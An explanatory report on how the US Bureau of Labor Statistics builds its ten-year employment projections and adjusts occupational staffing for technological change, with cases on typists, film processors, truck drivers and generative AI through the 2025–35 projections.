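# How the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead, and how it treats technological change

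## How BLS gets from population to jobs in each occupation

Every year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes estimates of how many jobs each industry and occupation will have ten years later. Its Employment Projections (EP) program covers about 300 industries and 800 occupations, according to BLS's *Employment Projections Data Overview*. BLS began this work soon after the Second World War to give returning veterans career information, and it published its first formal numerical projections in 1960 (BLS 2014). Students, jobseekers and career counselors use the projections to see which jobs are in demand. State workforce agencies base their own projections on them, and policymakers use both the national and state projections to decide which training programs to fund.

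The latest projections cover 2025 to 2035. In its *Employment Projections and Occupational Outlook Handbook News Release* (2026), dated 27 August 2026, BLS projects that total employment will grow from 170.3 million jobs to 176.2 million, a gain of 5.9 million, or 3.5 percent. Employment grew 10.9 percent over the previous decade, from 2015 to 2025. BLS gives figures for the base year (2025) and the projected year (2035) but not for the years between.

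BLS distinguishes its projections from forecasts, which are attempts to predict what will actually happen, usually in the near term. A projection describes what one would expect under stated assumptions. BLS assumes that broad social and demographic trends will continue, that existing laws will stay in force, and that no major war, natural disaster or pandemic will occur. It also assumes that the economy will be at roughly full employment in the projected year and that technology will change at about the same pace as in the past. The assumptions about employment and technology matter most for the rest of this section, and each enters the calculation at identifiable steps.

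The basic method has changed little since the late 1970s. *Employment Projections*, a chapter of BLS's Handbook of Methods, describes six steps: labor force, aggregate economy, final demand, industry output, industry employment and occupational employment. Roughly, BLS counts the available workers, estimates what they could produce and who will buy it, and then works back to the industries and occupations needed to supply it. Analysts go through the sequence several times, and they can revise the assumptions of an earlier step if a later one gives an implausible result.

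### Labor force

BLS starts with the Census Bureau's population projections, which depend on assumptions about births, deaths and net immigration. It excludes people on active military duty and people living in institutions. It then projects a participation rate, which is the share of people working or looking for work, for each group defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity.

To project each group's labor force participation rate, analysts smooth its past rates and convert them to logits. The logit of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Analysts then fit a straight line to the logits over time, extend it to the projected year and convert the result back into a rate. Using logits keeps the projected rate between 0 and 100 percent, whereas a straight line through the raw rates could eventually leave that range. After checking that the rates look reasonable across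 groups and over time, analysts multiply each one by the group's projected population and add up the results to get the projected labor force.

BLS projects that the labor force will grow from 170.8 million people in 2025 to 176.3 million in 2035, or 3.2 percent, after growing 8.7 percent in the previous decade. It expects 2.0 million fewer workers and jobseekers aged 16 to 24, while the number aged 75 and over rises 68 percent, to 3.7 million. Slower labor force growth explains most of the slowdown in job growth, so the headline projection of 3.5 percent job growth mainly reflects demographics rather than an estimate of what automation will do to employment.

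### Aggregate economy

BLS feeds its labor force projection into the US Macro Model (MAUS), a model of the whole economy that it licenses from S&P Global Market Intelligence. In the model, households plan their spending over a lifetime of changing income (life-cycle theory), and firms decide how much to invest by weighing what capital adds to output against what it costs (neoclassical theory). The model produces mutually consistent projections of GDP, its main components and total employment.

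BLS sets several critical variables through its own research and feeds them into the model: the labor force, the growth of real GDP and its composition, the growth of labor productivity (output per hour worked) and inflation. Energy prices and assumptions about fiscal and monetary policy also come from outside the model. Technology therefore first enters the projections as part of the productivity growth rate that BLS chooses. For the previous set, covering 2024–34, BLS's *Labor supply and factors affecting productivity* (2025) projects that output per hour in private nonfarm business will grow 1.7 percent a year, the same rate as over 2014–24.

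The model also reaches full employment in the projected year by design. BLS defines full employment as unemployment at the "nonaccelerating inflation rate of unemployment" (NAIRU), the rate at which inflation tends neither to speed up nor to slow down. GDP is then at its potential, and nobody is out of work because of a recession, though some people are still between jobs (frictional unemployment). In the 2024–34 projections, the unemployment rate for 2034 is 4.1 percent.

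BLS assumes full employment in the projected year because no one can predict whether 2035 will fall in a boom or a slump, and people who use the projections to plan careers and training need to know about lasting changes in the economy. Making the same assumption in every set of projections also makes it easier to compare one set with another. The base year doesn't have to be at full employment, so if it falls in a recession, part of the projected growth is recovery from that recession.

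In the current projections, BLS's *Real gross domestic product by major demand category* shows GDP growing 2.1 percent a year, from $23.9 trillion in 2025 to $29.3 trillion in 2035 (in 2017 dollars), or about 23 percent over the decade. Jobs grow only 3.5 percent, so output per job has to rise by about 18 percent. Productivity therefore accounts for about five-sixths of the projected GDP growth, while the growth in jobs comes almost entirely from growth in the labor force.

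### Final demand

GDP equals final demand, which is everything that households, investors, governments and foreigners buy for final use, minus imports. The total doesn't show how many nurses or welders the economy will need, so BLS breaks it down into commodities, a term that here includes services.

BLS projects consumer spending with equations named after the economists Hendrik Houthakker and Lester Taylor. Spending on each type of product depends on disposable income, prices and a variable representing habit or the stock of the product people already own. Investment in each type of equipment depends on GDP, the existing capital stock and the rental cost of capital. BLS then uses a "bridge table", estimated from past accounts, to divide each spending category among specific commodities. It models imports and exports directly by commodity. Analysts adjust these initial results when their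 research finds a change that the historical data would not reflect.

BLS also converts final demand from the prices buyers pay to the amounts producers receive. If a customer pays $20 for a sweater and $10 of that is the shop's markup, BLS assigns $10 to textiles and $10 to retail trade. If it assigned the whole $20 to textiles, it would project too many textile workers and too few shop assistants. The next step uses the resulting list of final demand for every commodity.

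### Industry output

Final demand leaves out what industries sell to one another. When a household buys a car, the steel in it is not a separate item in GDP, but steelworkers' jobs depend on the car's sale. BLS uses an input-output model to account for sales between industries.

BLS builds the model from tables that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency behind the US national accounts, compiles. A "use" table records which commodities each industry buys as inputs. A "make" table records which industries produce each commodity. BLS projects both tables to the target year from historical relationships and the projected final demand, and then applies BEA's formula:

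g = D(I − BD)⁻¹e

The symbols have these meanings:

- g is the list of total output for each industry, which is what BLS wants to find.
- e is the list of final demand for each commodity, from the previous step.
- B is the use table in coefficient form. Each column shows how much of every commodity one industry uses per dollar of its own output.
- D is the make table in coefficient form. Each column shows how the production of one commodity divides among industries.
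- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It plays the part of the number 1.
- The exponent −1 stands for the matrix inverse, the counterpart of dividing by a number.

BEA's *Mathematical Derivation of the Total Requirements Tables for Input-Output Analysis* (2017) gets to the formula in a few lines. Let q be the total output of each commodity and g the total output of each industry. Every commodity goes either to industries as an input (Bg) or to final buyers (e), so q = Bg + e. Each industry's output is its share of the commodities it helps to produce, so g = Dq. Substituting for g in the first equation gives q = BDq + e, or q = (I − BD)⁻¹e. Multiplying by D turns commodity output into industry output.

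In an invented economy with two industries, carmakers use 30 cents of steel per dollar of cars, and steelmakers use 10 cents of steel per dollar of steel. Each industry makes only its own product. Households buy $100 million of cars and no steel. The steel industry supplies $30 million to carmakers and uses a tenth of its own output, so it must produce 30 / 0.9, or about $33.3 million. The inverse does this calculation for some 300 industries at once, including what they buy from one another.

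BEA assumes that industries produce each commodity in fixed proportions, and the coefficients in B likewise fix the amount of each input an industry uses per unit of output. Technology can change those amounts. If carmakers replaced steel with aluminum, output and jobs would move from the steel industry to the aluminum industry even if no worker became more productive. BLS revises its projected tables to account for such changes in how industries make goods or provide services.

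### Industry employment

BLS now has to turn output into work. For each industry it estimates an equation for the total hours of wage and salary workers, using historical data. In outline:

hours = f(output, wage ÷ output price, time)

The first term is the industry's output, since more output generally requires more hours. The second is the industry's wage relative to the price of what it sells, which measures how expensive labor is to the employer. The third is a time trend, which BLS includes to capture technological change within the industry.

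The trend is a crude measure of technological change. It is a variable that rises by the same amount each year, and its coefficient estimates how much hours tended to drift each year after accounting for output and relative wages. The coefficient combines the effects of better machines, new software, reorganized work and anything else that moved steadily over the period, so it does not identify any particular technology. When BLS runs the equation forward, the drift continues, so the projection includes the industry's past pace of technological change before any analyst has formed a view about the future.

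Another set of equations projects average weekly hours from time and the unemployment rate. BLS divides total hours by average hours to get the number of jobs. To add the self-employed, it extrapolates the ratio of self-employed workers to total employment in each industry. BLS solves the equations separately for each industry, but the results have to agree with total employment from the macro model.

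Analysts then review each industry's implied productivity, which is projected output divided by projected hours, and compare its growth with the historical record. They also look for industries that may depart from past behavior because of new technology or for other reasons. To change a productivity figure, they adjust the industry's demand for employment, which moves output per hour in the opposite direction. BLS's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* identifies two ways that new technology affects projected employment, through industry productivity and through the mix of occupations within an industry.

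Higher productivity does not have to mean fewer jobs. Take an invented industry with 1,000 jobs in the base year. Over the decade its output rises 20 percent and its output per hour rises 15 percent, while average weekly hours stay the same. Employment in the projected year is:

1,000 × 1.20 / 1.15 ≈ 1,043 jobs

Without the productivity gain, the industry would have needed 1,200 workers to produce the same output. The gain removes about 157 of those jobs, but the industry still ends the decade with more workers than it had at the start. If productivity had risen 25 percent instead, employment would have fallen to 960. Employment falls when productivity grows faster than output, so guessing how a technology will affect jobs also requires guessing how demand for the product will change.

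### Occupational employment

In the last step, BLS divides each industry's jobs among occupations in the National Employment Matrix, a table of employment by occupation within each industry for the base year and the projected year. An industry's staffing pattern is the share of its jobs in each occupation.

Suppose bookkeepers hold 10 percent of the jobs in the invented industry. They number 100 in the base year and will number about 104 in the projected year if their share stays the same. Analysts often expect a share to change, and they express the change as a change factor, which the next section explains. The shares must still add up to 100 percent, so cutting one occupation's share raises the others unless analysts adjust those too.

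BLS adds up an occupation's jobs across all industries and its self-employed workers to get the national figure. An occupation can therefore grow while its share of every industry shrinks, if the industries employing it grow fast enough. BLS also estimates how many workers will leave each occupation, either to move to another occupation or to stop working. In most occupations, these departures create many more openings than growth does, and employers can keep hiring even in a shrinking occupation.

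### When every industry becomes more productive

The worked example concerned one industry. If a new technology raised productivity in all industries at once, the projected job total would not fall in the BLS framework. In the technical note to its August 2026 *Employment Projections* release, BLS describes what would happen if artificial intelligence sped up productivity growth evenly across the economy: "output is higher, productivity is higher, and employment is the same."

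Because BLS assumes full employment in the projected year, its projection of total employment depends little on productivity. BLS first projects the labor force from population and participation rates, then requires unemployment to equal the NAIRU. Together these fix the number of people at work within narrow limits. If each worker produces more, the economy reaches full employment at a higher level of GDP, and demand has to rise to match the additional output.

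The same result holds in the invented industry if productivity in every industry rises by a further 10 percent over the decade and demand for every industry's output rises in step. The invented industry's output is then 1.20 × 1.10 = 1.32 times its base-year level, and its productivity is 1.15 × 1.10 = 1.265 times its base-year level. Employment is 1,000 × 1.32 / 1.265, which is again 1,043. The additional 10 percent cancels out in every other industry too.

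The cancellation is exact only if buyers spread their additional spending evenly too. Richer households may devote a larger share of their spending to healthcare and a smaller share to food, and the consumption equations in the final demand step let spending on each product respond differently to income. Jobs would then move between industries, but the labor force would still determine the total. Jobs would also move if productivity grew faster in some industries than in others. BLS says its methods could capture such differences but that it has no data on which to base them.

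BLS assumes full employment before it calculates total jobs, so nobody can use its projection of 176.2 million jobs in 2035 to test whether technology will cause mass unemployment. For the same reason, BLS projects no overall labor shortage or surplus. The projected labor force of 176.3 million people is close to the number of jobs, but this is not evidence of a shortage or surplus, because the labor force includes unemployed people and one person may hold two jobs.

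### Where the base-year figures come from

All of this needs a starting table, and no single survey supplies one. BLS assembles the base-year matrix from four sources.

BLS takes the number of wage and salary jobs in most industries from the Current Employment Statistics survey, which collects payroll data from employers. Where the matrix lists more detailed industries than that survey provides, BLS divides the totals using the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. It then splits each industry's jobs among occupations using staffing patterns from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey, which also collects data from employers.

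Employer surveys miss the self-employed, people who work in private households and most farm workers, so BLS uses the Current Population Survey (CPS) for these workers. This is the household survey that also supplies the participation rates in the first step. The CPS counts people, while the payroll survey counts jobs, so BLS treats each person in the CPS data as holding one job. The CPS also uses broader occupations than the matrix, and BLS splits them into detailed ones using the proportions in the OEWS data. The number of self-employed workers in a small occupation is therefore partly an estimate even in the base year. BLS warns that its projections for the self-employed tend to be more volatile than those for wage and salary workers.

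The 2025 base year also lacks household data for October, because the federal government shutdown stopped the CPS that month and BLS did not collect the data afterwards.

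## How analysts change an industry's mix of occupations: typists, film processors and truck drivers

The hours equation captures only technology's effect on an industry's total need for labor. A new accounting program might reduce an insurer's need for bookkeepers but not for sales agents. To account for this, BLS analysts adjust the industry's staffing pattern by multiplying an occupation's share of the industry's jobs in the base year by a change factor. A factor of 0.8 cuts the share by a fifth, and 1.2 raises it by a fifth.

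*Understanding industry staffing patterns* (Sommers 2011) compared the 2008–18 projections with a version that kept every industry's base-year staffing pattern. The change factors moved about 4.5 million jobs from one occupation to another, or 2.7 percent of all the jobs projected for 2018. They took a net 788,000 jobs from office and administrative support occupations and added 383,000 to business and financial occupations, nearly a third of the latter's projected growth.

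### Where a change factor comes from

Analysts begin by looking at how an occupation's share of an industry's jobs has changed in the employer survey that supplies the base-year staffing patterns. Trends are hard to measure from this survey. When Sommers wrote, each year's estimates pooled answers collected over three years, so BLS advised comparing only years at least four apart. A change in the occupational classification could also look like a change in staffing. Even a real trend may not last. Logging equipment operators' share of logging jobs had been growing rapidly, but Sommers thought this unlikely to continue as the machines matured and productivity gains slowed.

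Analysts therefore also read articles, news stories and other organizations' projections, and they interview experts. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) write in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* that BLS staff have heard about AI from researchers, economists and professors, among others. The Handbook of Methods does not explain how analysts choose their experts or what they do when experts disagree.

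Analysts use this research to identify changes that will raise or lower demand for an occupation within an industry. BLS sorts these changes into five categories and publishes the main changes, with a short reason for each, in Table 1.12. The examples below come from the 2024–34 edition.

| Category | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand change | What the industry produces | Sales managers lose share at car dealers as online sales reduce the need for showroom staff |
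| Sourcing change | Who employs the workers | Human resources specialists gain share in temporary help firms as other companies contract out this work |
| Productivity change | How the occupation produces its output | Insurance underwriters lose share as automated systems process more applications |
| Occupational substitution | Which occupation does the task | Computer programmers lose share in computer systems design as other computer occupations do more programming |
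| Capital/labor substitution | Whether a worker or a machine does the task | Compensation and benefits managers lose share as employers automate the work with specialized software (and outsource some of it) |

One technology can fall under several of these headings. Software may make underwriters faster, do a task that a manager used to do, or make the task easy enough for someone in another occupation. Changes can also have opposite effects. BLS expects an aging population to increase demand for personal financial advisors, but it also expects automated "robo-advisors" to take some of their work. Analysts estimate the size of each effect and combine the estimates into one number, which in this case raises the advisors' share.

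Analysts can't research every combination of industry and occupation. The 2008–18 matrix had 293 industries and 750 occupations, or about 220,000 possible combinations, although many were empty. According to Sommers, analysts reviewed a combination if the industry had at least 1,000 workers in the occupation and at least 1 percent of the occupation's total employment. Among these, they tended to concentrate on the occupations and industries that BLS covers in its career guides.

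Specialists from inside and outside the projections program then review the results, each from the perspective of their own field. The review is partly a check for consistency. If analysts expect a technology to change an industry's staffing, the industry's projected productivity should fit that change.

### From a judgment to a number

For the 2002–12 projections, BLS gave its analysts a common scale for raising or lowering an occupation's share of an industry's employment: 10 percent for a small change, 20 percent for a moderate one, 35 percent for a large one and 50 percent for a very large one. Analysts were making hundreds of these decisions, and BLS wanted them to be consistent, according to its *Factors Affecting Industry Employment and Occupational Utilization, 2002–12*.

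That scale is now more than twenty years old. Sommers lists ranges around much the same values for 2008–18. A moderate decrease meant a factor between 0.725 and 0.85, and a very large decrease meant a factor below 0.575. Neither the current Handbook nor the 2024–34 edition of table 1.12 has an equivalent scale. The table gives the category, direction and reason for a change but not its size. Readers can estimate the factor by dividing an occupation's projected share of an industry's employment by its base-year share, using the National Employment Matrix. This estimate will differ slightly from the factor the analyst chose, because BLS rescales the shares afterwards.

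The invented industry from the previous section, which grows from 1,000 jobs to 1,043, shows the effect of rescaling. Suppose an analyst makes a moderate cut in the bookkeepers' share, from 10 percent to 8 percent, and leaves every other occupation's share alone. The shares now add up to 98 percent. Dividing each by 0.98 brings the total back to 100 percent and raises the bookkeepers' share to 8.16 percent, so they end the decade with about 85 jobs (1,043 × 0.0816).

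| Cut on the 2002–12 scale | Share before rescaling | Share after rescaling | Bookkeepers in the projected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.0% | 104 |
| Small (10%) | 9.0% | 9.1% | 95 |
| Moderate (20%) | 8.0% | 8.2% | 85 |
| Large (35%) | 6.5% | 6.7% | 70 |
| Very large (50%) | 5.0% | 5.3% | 55 |

The industry started with 100 bookkeepers and grows so slowly that even a small cut turns growth into decline. The difference between "moderate" and "very large" is 30 jobs out of 100, and the choice depends on an analyst's judgment of how far and how fast a technology will spread.

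Rescaling also weakens the cut, so the analyst who wanted to reduce the bookkeepers' share by 20 percent reduced it by only about 18 percent. The difference is much greater for a dominant occupation. If bookkeepers held half of the industry's jobs, a 20 percent cut would take them from 50 percent to 40, and rescaling would raise them to about 44. Sommers warns that rescaling can also produce anomalies, especially in combinations that analysts are not reviewing. BLS now checks the rescaled shares extensively to catch unintended changes.

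States also use the national factors in their own projections. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *Methodology*, which Arizona adopted from New Mexico and California, describes the procedure. A state projects employment in its own industries, applies BLS's national change factors to its own staffing patterns, and then adjusts the results to match its industry totals. If BLS underestimates how quickly an occupation is disappearing, the states will tend to repeat the mistake.

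### Typists

In the early 1980s, offices were replacing typewriters with word processors, which let typists correct a document without retyping it. In BLS's *Occupational employment projections through 1995*, Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein (1983) wrote that typists were "apt to decline due to word processors".

The next set of projections covered 1984–95. In *Occupational employment projections*, Silvestri and Lukasiewicz (1985) expected typists to make up a smaller share of employment in virtually every industry. But they expected the number of typists to rise in many industries, because the industry's growth would outweigh the effect of the technology.

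*Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections* (Veneri, 1997) compared BLS's projections with actual employment in 1995. BLS had projected that employment of typists and word processors would rise 3.5 percent, from 922,000 to 954,000, but it fell 28 percent, to 662,000. BLS correctly expected their share of all jobs to fall, but it projected a drop of about 10 percent and the actual drop was about 41 percent. That underestimate led it to project a rise in employment instead of a fall.

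An error like this can come from the industry projections or from the staffing patterns, so Veneri tested each separately. When she combined BLS's projected staffing patterns with actual industry employment in 1995, the projection for typists was off by 55.5 percent. When she combined the actual staffing patterns with BLS's projected industry employment, it was off by only 8.2 percent. The error therefore came mainly from the change factors. The published projection was off by 44 percent, less than in the first test, because BLS had also underestimated total employment, which offset part of the error.

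According to Veneri, analysts had assumed that a very large number of workplaces already used word processing equipment, so they didn't expect the decline in typists' employment to accelerate. They also failed to anticipate how far computing would advance. They misjudged the timing of the decline as much as its size, because they thought adoption was further along than it was.

The scale that BLS used at the time may have made matters worse. In the 1984–95 projections, a small change meant 1 to 4 percent, a moderate one 5 to 9 percent, a significant one 10 to 20 percent, and a very significant one more than 20 percent. By the time it prepared its 1994–2005 projections, BLS had adopted wider steps of 10, 20, 35 and 50 percent. A moderate cut of 7 percent on the old scale would leave the invented industry with 98 bookkeepers, compared with 85 after a moderate cut on the later one.

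Still, analysts could project a steep decline under the old scale when they were convinced that one was coming. BLS projected that the number of stenographers would fall 41 percent between 1984 and 1995, and it fell 39 percent.

By the 2002–12 projections they were convinced about typists too. BLS's *Factors changing occupational utilization, 2002–12* lists "very large decreases" for word processors and typists across all industries, because technology was allowing other workers to do the typing themselves. In *Occupations with the largest job decline, 2002-12*, BLS projects a fall from 241,000 jobs to 148,000, or 39 percent. The scale roughly reproduces this number. BLS expected nonfarm wage and salary employment to grow about 16.5 percent, and halving an occupation's share while total employment grows that much reduces its jobs by about 42 percent. (BLS had changed its occupational classification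 in the meantime, so the 241,000 typists of 2002 are not directly comparable with the 662,000 of 1995.)

### Film processors

Photographic process workers developed film, made prints and retouched images. Machovec and colleagues use them as an example of BLS anticipating a technology's effect on employment. In the early 2000s digital cameras were about to displace most film cameras, but employment of these workers had not yet begun to fall in the historical data. Analysts could see what was replacing film and how quickly people were switching, so they adjusted the models and projected a decline of 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014.

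Employment fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800 in 2014. The projection had implied about 66,000 jobs that year, more than twice the actual number. By 2023, employment had fallen to 9,200.

BLS had been even more cautious in its previous projections, for 2002–12. It listed only "small decreases" in these workers' share of each industry's jobs, reasoning that people could now print and alter photographs on their own computers. In the accompanying career guide, the Department of Labor's *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators* told jobseekers to expect "little or no employment growth".

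Two years after the 2004–14 projections, BLS was much more pessimistic. In its *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators* for 2006–16, it projected a 45 percent decline, from 73,000 jobs to 40,000. But employment was already well below 40,000 in 2014, two years before the projection period ended, if Machovec and colleagues' figures cover the same combined group of process workers and machine operators, as they appear to.

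In the 2006–16 guide, BLS also projected that remaining demand for professionals would slow the decline. It expected that many casual photographers would not buy the equipment to print their own pictures. Self-service machines and online ordering would meet most of their demand, but professionals would meet some of it and would also continue to develop film for people with older cameras.

BLS identified the right technology and the right direction early enough to be useful. Someone considering the trade in 2005 would have been right to heed the projected decline of 24 percent, but the real decline was almost three times as large, so the projection would have badly misled a state agency deciding how many training places to keep open. BLS updated its projections often, and each new set came closer to what was happening, but it was still catching up with a decline already under way.

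### Truck drivers

BLS made no adjustment for self-driving vehicles during the 2010s, although many people speculated that they would soon replace truck drivers. Machovec and colleagues explain that BLS generally changes its models only when its research gives clear expectations about a technology's effect on employment. Analysts judged the possible effects of self-driving vehicles too uncertain and unlikely to arrive in the short to medium term. They expected regulation and public safety concerns to delay the technology's use in actual work.

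Employment of heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers rose roughly 30 percent, from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. Machovec and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that autonomous trucking had not yet meaningfully affected employment. If BLS had even moderately lowered its projection for truck drivers in 2012, it would have steered people away from an occupation that added half a million jobs.

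This is good evidence that BLS was right about timing. It shows little about how well BLS judges the size of an effect, because there was no effect to measure. The growth in employment also does not show that the projection was accurate, because Machovec and colleagues do not report how much growth BLS had expected.

Driverless trucks have since begun carrying freight for paying customers, on a small scale. In late 2025 Trucking Dive reported that Pittsburgh-based Aurora Innovation had five driverless trucks making regular deliveries and had passed 100,000 driverless miles on public roads. These trucks still carried a human observer at the request of the truck maker Paccar, which was concerned about prototype parts. In February 2026 Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* reported that Aurora was expanding to ten routes and planned to begin running trucks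 with no one in the cab in the second quarter.

Aurora announced its second generation of driverless trucks in July 2026, starting on the route between Dallas and Houston (Lockridge 2026, *Heavy Duty Trucking*). It plans to use them across its whole network in the southern United States. The new hardware costs half as much to build as the old and should last a million miles, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*. Aurora has so far sold freight transport rather than trucks, but it expects to offer the trucks to customers in 2027.

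A service of this size can hardly affect an occupation of more than 2 million people yet. In 2012, BLS could justify leaving driverless trucks out of its projections because the technology was not ready. Driverless trucks entered commercial service before the 2025–35 decade began, so leaving them out now would depend on trucking companies adopting them slowly.

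## Generative AI in the projections from 2023–33 to 2025–35

BLS analysts had to decide how far to depart from past trends to account for generative AI, which produces text, code, images and other content, before the technology had much effect on employment data. They had faced the same difficulty with digital cameras and driverless trucks. BLS adjusted several occupations for AI in its 2023–33 projections, using what it knew in June 2024, and has published two more sets since.

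BLS staff used published exposure scores to choose which of about 800 occupations to research. These scores estimate how much AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks. In their poster *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, staff explain that they started with scores that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021 and later updated them using scores from Eloundou and colleagues. A high score made an occupation a candidate for research but did not determine its projection.

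Analysts then looked at how AI might change the occupation's tasks and what might sustain demand for its workers. Civil engineers, for example, can use AI to fit a building's mechanical and electrical systems to the building code, but regulations still require a professional engineer to review and approve the work. Machovec and colleagues expected strong demand for engineering to offset any gain in efficiency, and BLS projected that employment of civil engineers would grow 6.5 percent from 2023 to 2033.

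In the August 2026 release, BLS describes its adjustments for new technology as conservative and gives "convincing evidence for a long-term structural change" as an example of what would justify an adjustment. When the evidence is mixed, BLS keeps the historical trend, so it projects that a growing occupation will continue to grow.

### Four occupations in the 2023–33 projections

The evidence on how AI would affect employment of software developers was mixed. AI can write, test and document code, so a company needs fewer developers to produce a given amount of software. But higher productivity may also make software cheaper and increase demand for it, and companies need developers to build and maintain AI systems. Machovec and colleagues found no clear evidence that the productivity gains would outweigh the added demand. BLS projected that employment would grow 17.9 percent, from 1.69 million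 jobs in 2023 to 2.00 million in 2033.

BLS projected that employment of paralegals and legal assistants would grow 1.2 percent, from 366,200 jobs to 370,500. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can search and summarize legal documents, work that takes up much of a paralegal's time. Lawyers also benefit from LLMs, but they still have to check the output for errors and advise clients in person, so BLS projected faster growth for them, 5.2 percent.

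AI was also one reason BLS projected only 1.6 percent growth for the legal services industry, compared with 4.0 percent for all jobs. About three-quarters of paralegals worked in that industry in 2024, according to BLS's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. BLS projected that paralegal jobs would grow only slightly more slowly than the industry, so it probably made little further cut to paralegals' share of the industry's jobs.

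Claims adjusters estimate how much an insurer should pay for damage to a house or car. Insurers already use drones to photograph damage without sending anyone to the site. Machovec and colleagues expected AI to analyze the photographs, draft the first payout estimate, and summarize policies and other documents. BLS projected that employment would fall 4.4 percent, from 345,200 jobs to 330,000.

BLS also projected a 5.0 percent decline for customer service representatives, whose core tasks it considered among the easiest for generative AI to replicate. Its staff expected chatbots to sort customers' problems and leave the harder ones to people, so that fewer representatives could serve more customers. But *Customer Service Representatives* shows that BLS had already projected a decline of about 5 percent in its previous set of projections, for 2022–32, so further research on generative AI did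 not make the projected decline steeper.

### What changed in the next two sets

| Occupation | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | +15.8% | +10.2% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | +0.2% | No lower than about −3.5% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4% | −5.1% | −5.5% |
| Customer service representatives | −5.0% | −5.5% | −5.3% |
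| All occupations | +4.0% | +3.1% | +3.5% |

The 2025–35 entry for paralegals is an upper limit on any decline rather than a projection. Paralegals are not among the 30 occupations in BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines*, so any decline must be smaller than the smallest one listed, 13,200 jobs.

The projection for software developers changed most. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives BLS's 2024–34 projection as growth from 1,693,800 jobs to 1,961,400. In the 2025–35 set, BLS projects growth from 1,717,800 to 1,892,600, which is fewer developers in 2035 than it previously expected in 2033. Between the 2023–33 and 2025–35 sets, the projected ten-year gain fell from about 304,000 jobs to 175,000. Projected growth in all computer occupations also roughly halved, from 11.7 percent to 6 percent, while projected growth in total employment slowed much less.

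In its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, BLS attributes the remaining growth to AI, robotics, security software and the spread of software into consumer products, but these factors do not explain why growth has slowed. BLS promised a Monthly Labor Review article on the 2025–35 projections for later in 2026, but at the start of December its *Projections Overviews* (2026) page still listed the article as forthcoming. The previous article, *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), came out about four months after the projections it covered.

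BLS changed its view of database administrators more sharply. For 2023–33 it projected 8.2 percent growth, because companies adopting AI would need better-organized data. Machovec and colleagues expected this demand to outweigh the effect of AI doing many of these workers' tasks. In the 2024–34 edition of table 1.12, BLS lowered the occupation's share of jobs across all industries, citing automation and the merging of its tasks into other roles. For 2025–35 it projects a 0.1 percent decline, according to WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026), which republishes BLS data.

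The projected percentage declines for claims adjusters and customer service representatives barely changed, but base-year employment in these occupations did. There were 345,200 claims adjuster jobs in 2023, 356,100 in 2024 and 376,100 in 2025. BLS projected a slightly steeper percentage decline each time, even as the occupation grew. It now projects 355,500 jobs in 2035, more than in 2023.

These adjustments are modest. In the 2024–34 projections, BLS expects total employment to grow 3.1 percent and claims adjusters' employment to fall 5.1 percent, so the adjusters' share of all jobs falls about 8 percent. Customer service representatives' share also falls about 8 percent. On the scale BLS used for 2002–12, even a 10 percent cut in an occupation's share counted as small. Yet BLS says it cut the adjusters' share because software and AI "will automate much of this work".

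### AI as a source of jobs and a drag on them

In the 2025–35 projections, BLS expects AI to increase employment in the industries that supply it with electricity, computing and research. It projects that utilities will add 58,800 jobs, nearly all in electric power, partly because data centers need more electricity. It projects another 120,400 jobs in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. Professional, scientific and technical services are projected to add 926,700 jobs, the second-largest gain of any sector, partly because of demand for AI systems, research and consulting.

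| Sector, industry or occupation | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | +4.9% | +9.8% |
| Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | +20.3% | +25.1% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | +7.5% | +8.6% |
| Data scientists | +33.5% | +34.6% |
| All computer and mathematical occupations | +10.1% | +7.3% |
| Sales and related occupations | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support occupations | −3.9% | −4.0% |

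BLS projects that office and administrative support occupations will lose 752,100 jobs, more than any other major group. It expects automation tools, including AI, to reduce demand for several of these occupations. It also expects AI and online shopping to reduce employment in sales, and says AI may limit demand for some jobs in arts and media.

Between the two sets, BLS raised its projections for the industries that supply AI much more than it lowered those for office work. The projected decline in office jobs is almost the same as before, and the projected decline in sales jobs is smaller. The largest downward revision in the table is to computer and mathematical occupations, even though BLS expects AI to increase demand for many of them.

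None of these figures measures AI's effect alone, and BLS warns in its FAQ that they can't be used to isolate the effect of any single technology. Employment of word processors and typists, for instance, is still declining four decades after BLS first expected word processing to reduce it. BLS projects a fall of 34 percent, from 40,400 jobs to 26,500. TechInformed reports that BLS attributes this decline partly to machine learning and partly to other workers doing their own typing, and that BLS attributes the decline in telephone operators to automated phone systems.

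### The AI exposure categories

With the 2025–35 projections, BLS published a separate table that rates each occupation's exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. It combined five outside sources, which it describes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three estimate theoretical exposure, meaning what AI could do:

- Felten, Raj and Seamans surveyed people online about whether ten applications of AI relate to the abilities that workers need. The data date from 2020.
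- Eloundou and colleagues asked experts and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, whether an LLM could at least halve the time a task takes.
- Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the same approach using an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The other two use records of what people and software have asked AI to do:

- Massenkoff and McCrory, of the AI company Anthropic, matched work-related uses of its Claude models to occupational tasks. They gave more weight to tasks that people tend to hand over to Claude than to tasks on which they work with it.
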